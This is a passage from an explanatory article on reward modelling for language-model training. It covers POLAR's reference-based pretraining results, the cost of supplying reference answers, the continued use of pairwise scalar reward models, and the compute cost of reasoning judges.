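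References alone added about 1 point to the conventional result, and the pretraining added another 2.4. Imitating the reference answers directly didn't improve results, so POLAR's gain didn't come merely from access to good answers. POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 47.4 to 56.3, while a WorldPM model ten times POLAR's size raised it to 49.6.

#### What the reference costs

A reference answer ties the score to the prompt and so supports premise 3, but someone has to provide one for every training prompt. That gives up part of the original case for reward models, which was that people can recognise a good answer more easily than write one. A strong language model can write the references, but then the reward depends on that model's quality and tendencies. An excellent answer to an open-ended request may also look nothing like the reference. Several references per prompt could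 help, but would take more work to produce. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference from a different prompt can work if the two problems need similar reasoning, but they have not yet tested this systematically.

### Where pairwise reward models still stand

Developers use different rewards for different tasks. In maths and coding, rewards based on a program's check of the response have been highly effective. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wrote in March 2026 that learning from human or AI feedback remained the predominant approach for tasks without such a check, with a reward model or a language-model judge providing the score. One example from 2026 is Amazon's Rufus-Air team, which used a scalar reward model, trained on pairs, in its last training stage. Developers also combine signals, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it added user ratings to its main reward for GPT-4o.

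Scalar models need less compute than reasoning judges because they write no text. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate reasoning judge wrote about 980 tokens for each score. Running the judges took as many processors as training the policy, and judges that compared two responses at a time made training about six times slower still.

Most of the alternatives also use preference labels. STEP-GRM, RightDiff and the critique-based method all reward verdicts that match the labels in preference datasets, and POLAR uses human rankings in its second stage. Mistakes that labelers share can still reach the policy through any of these methods.
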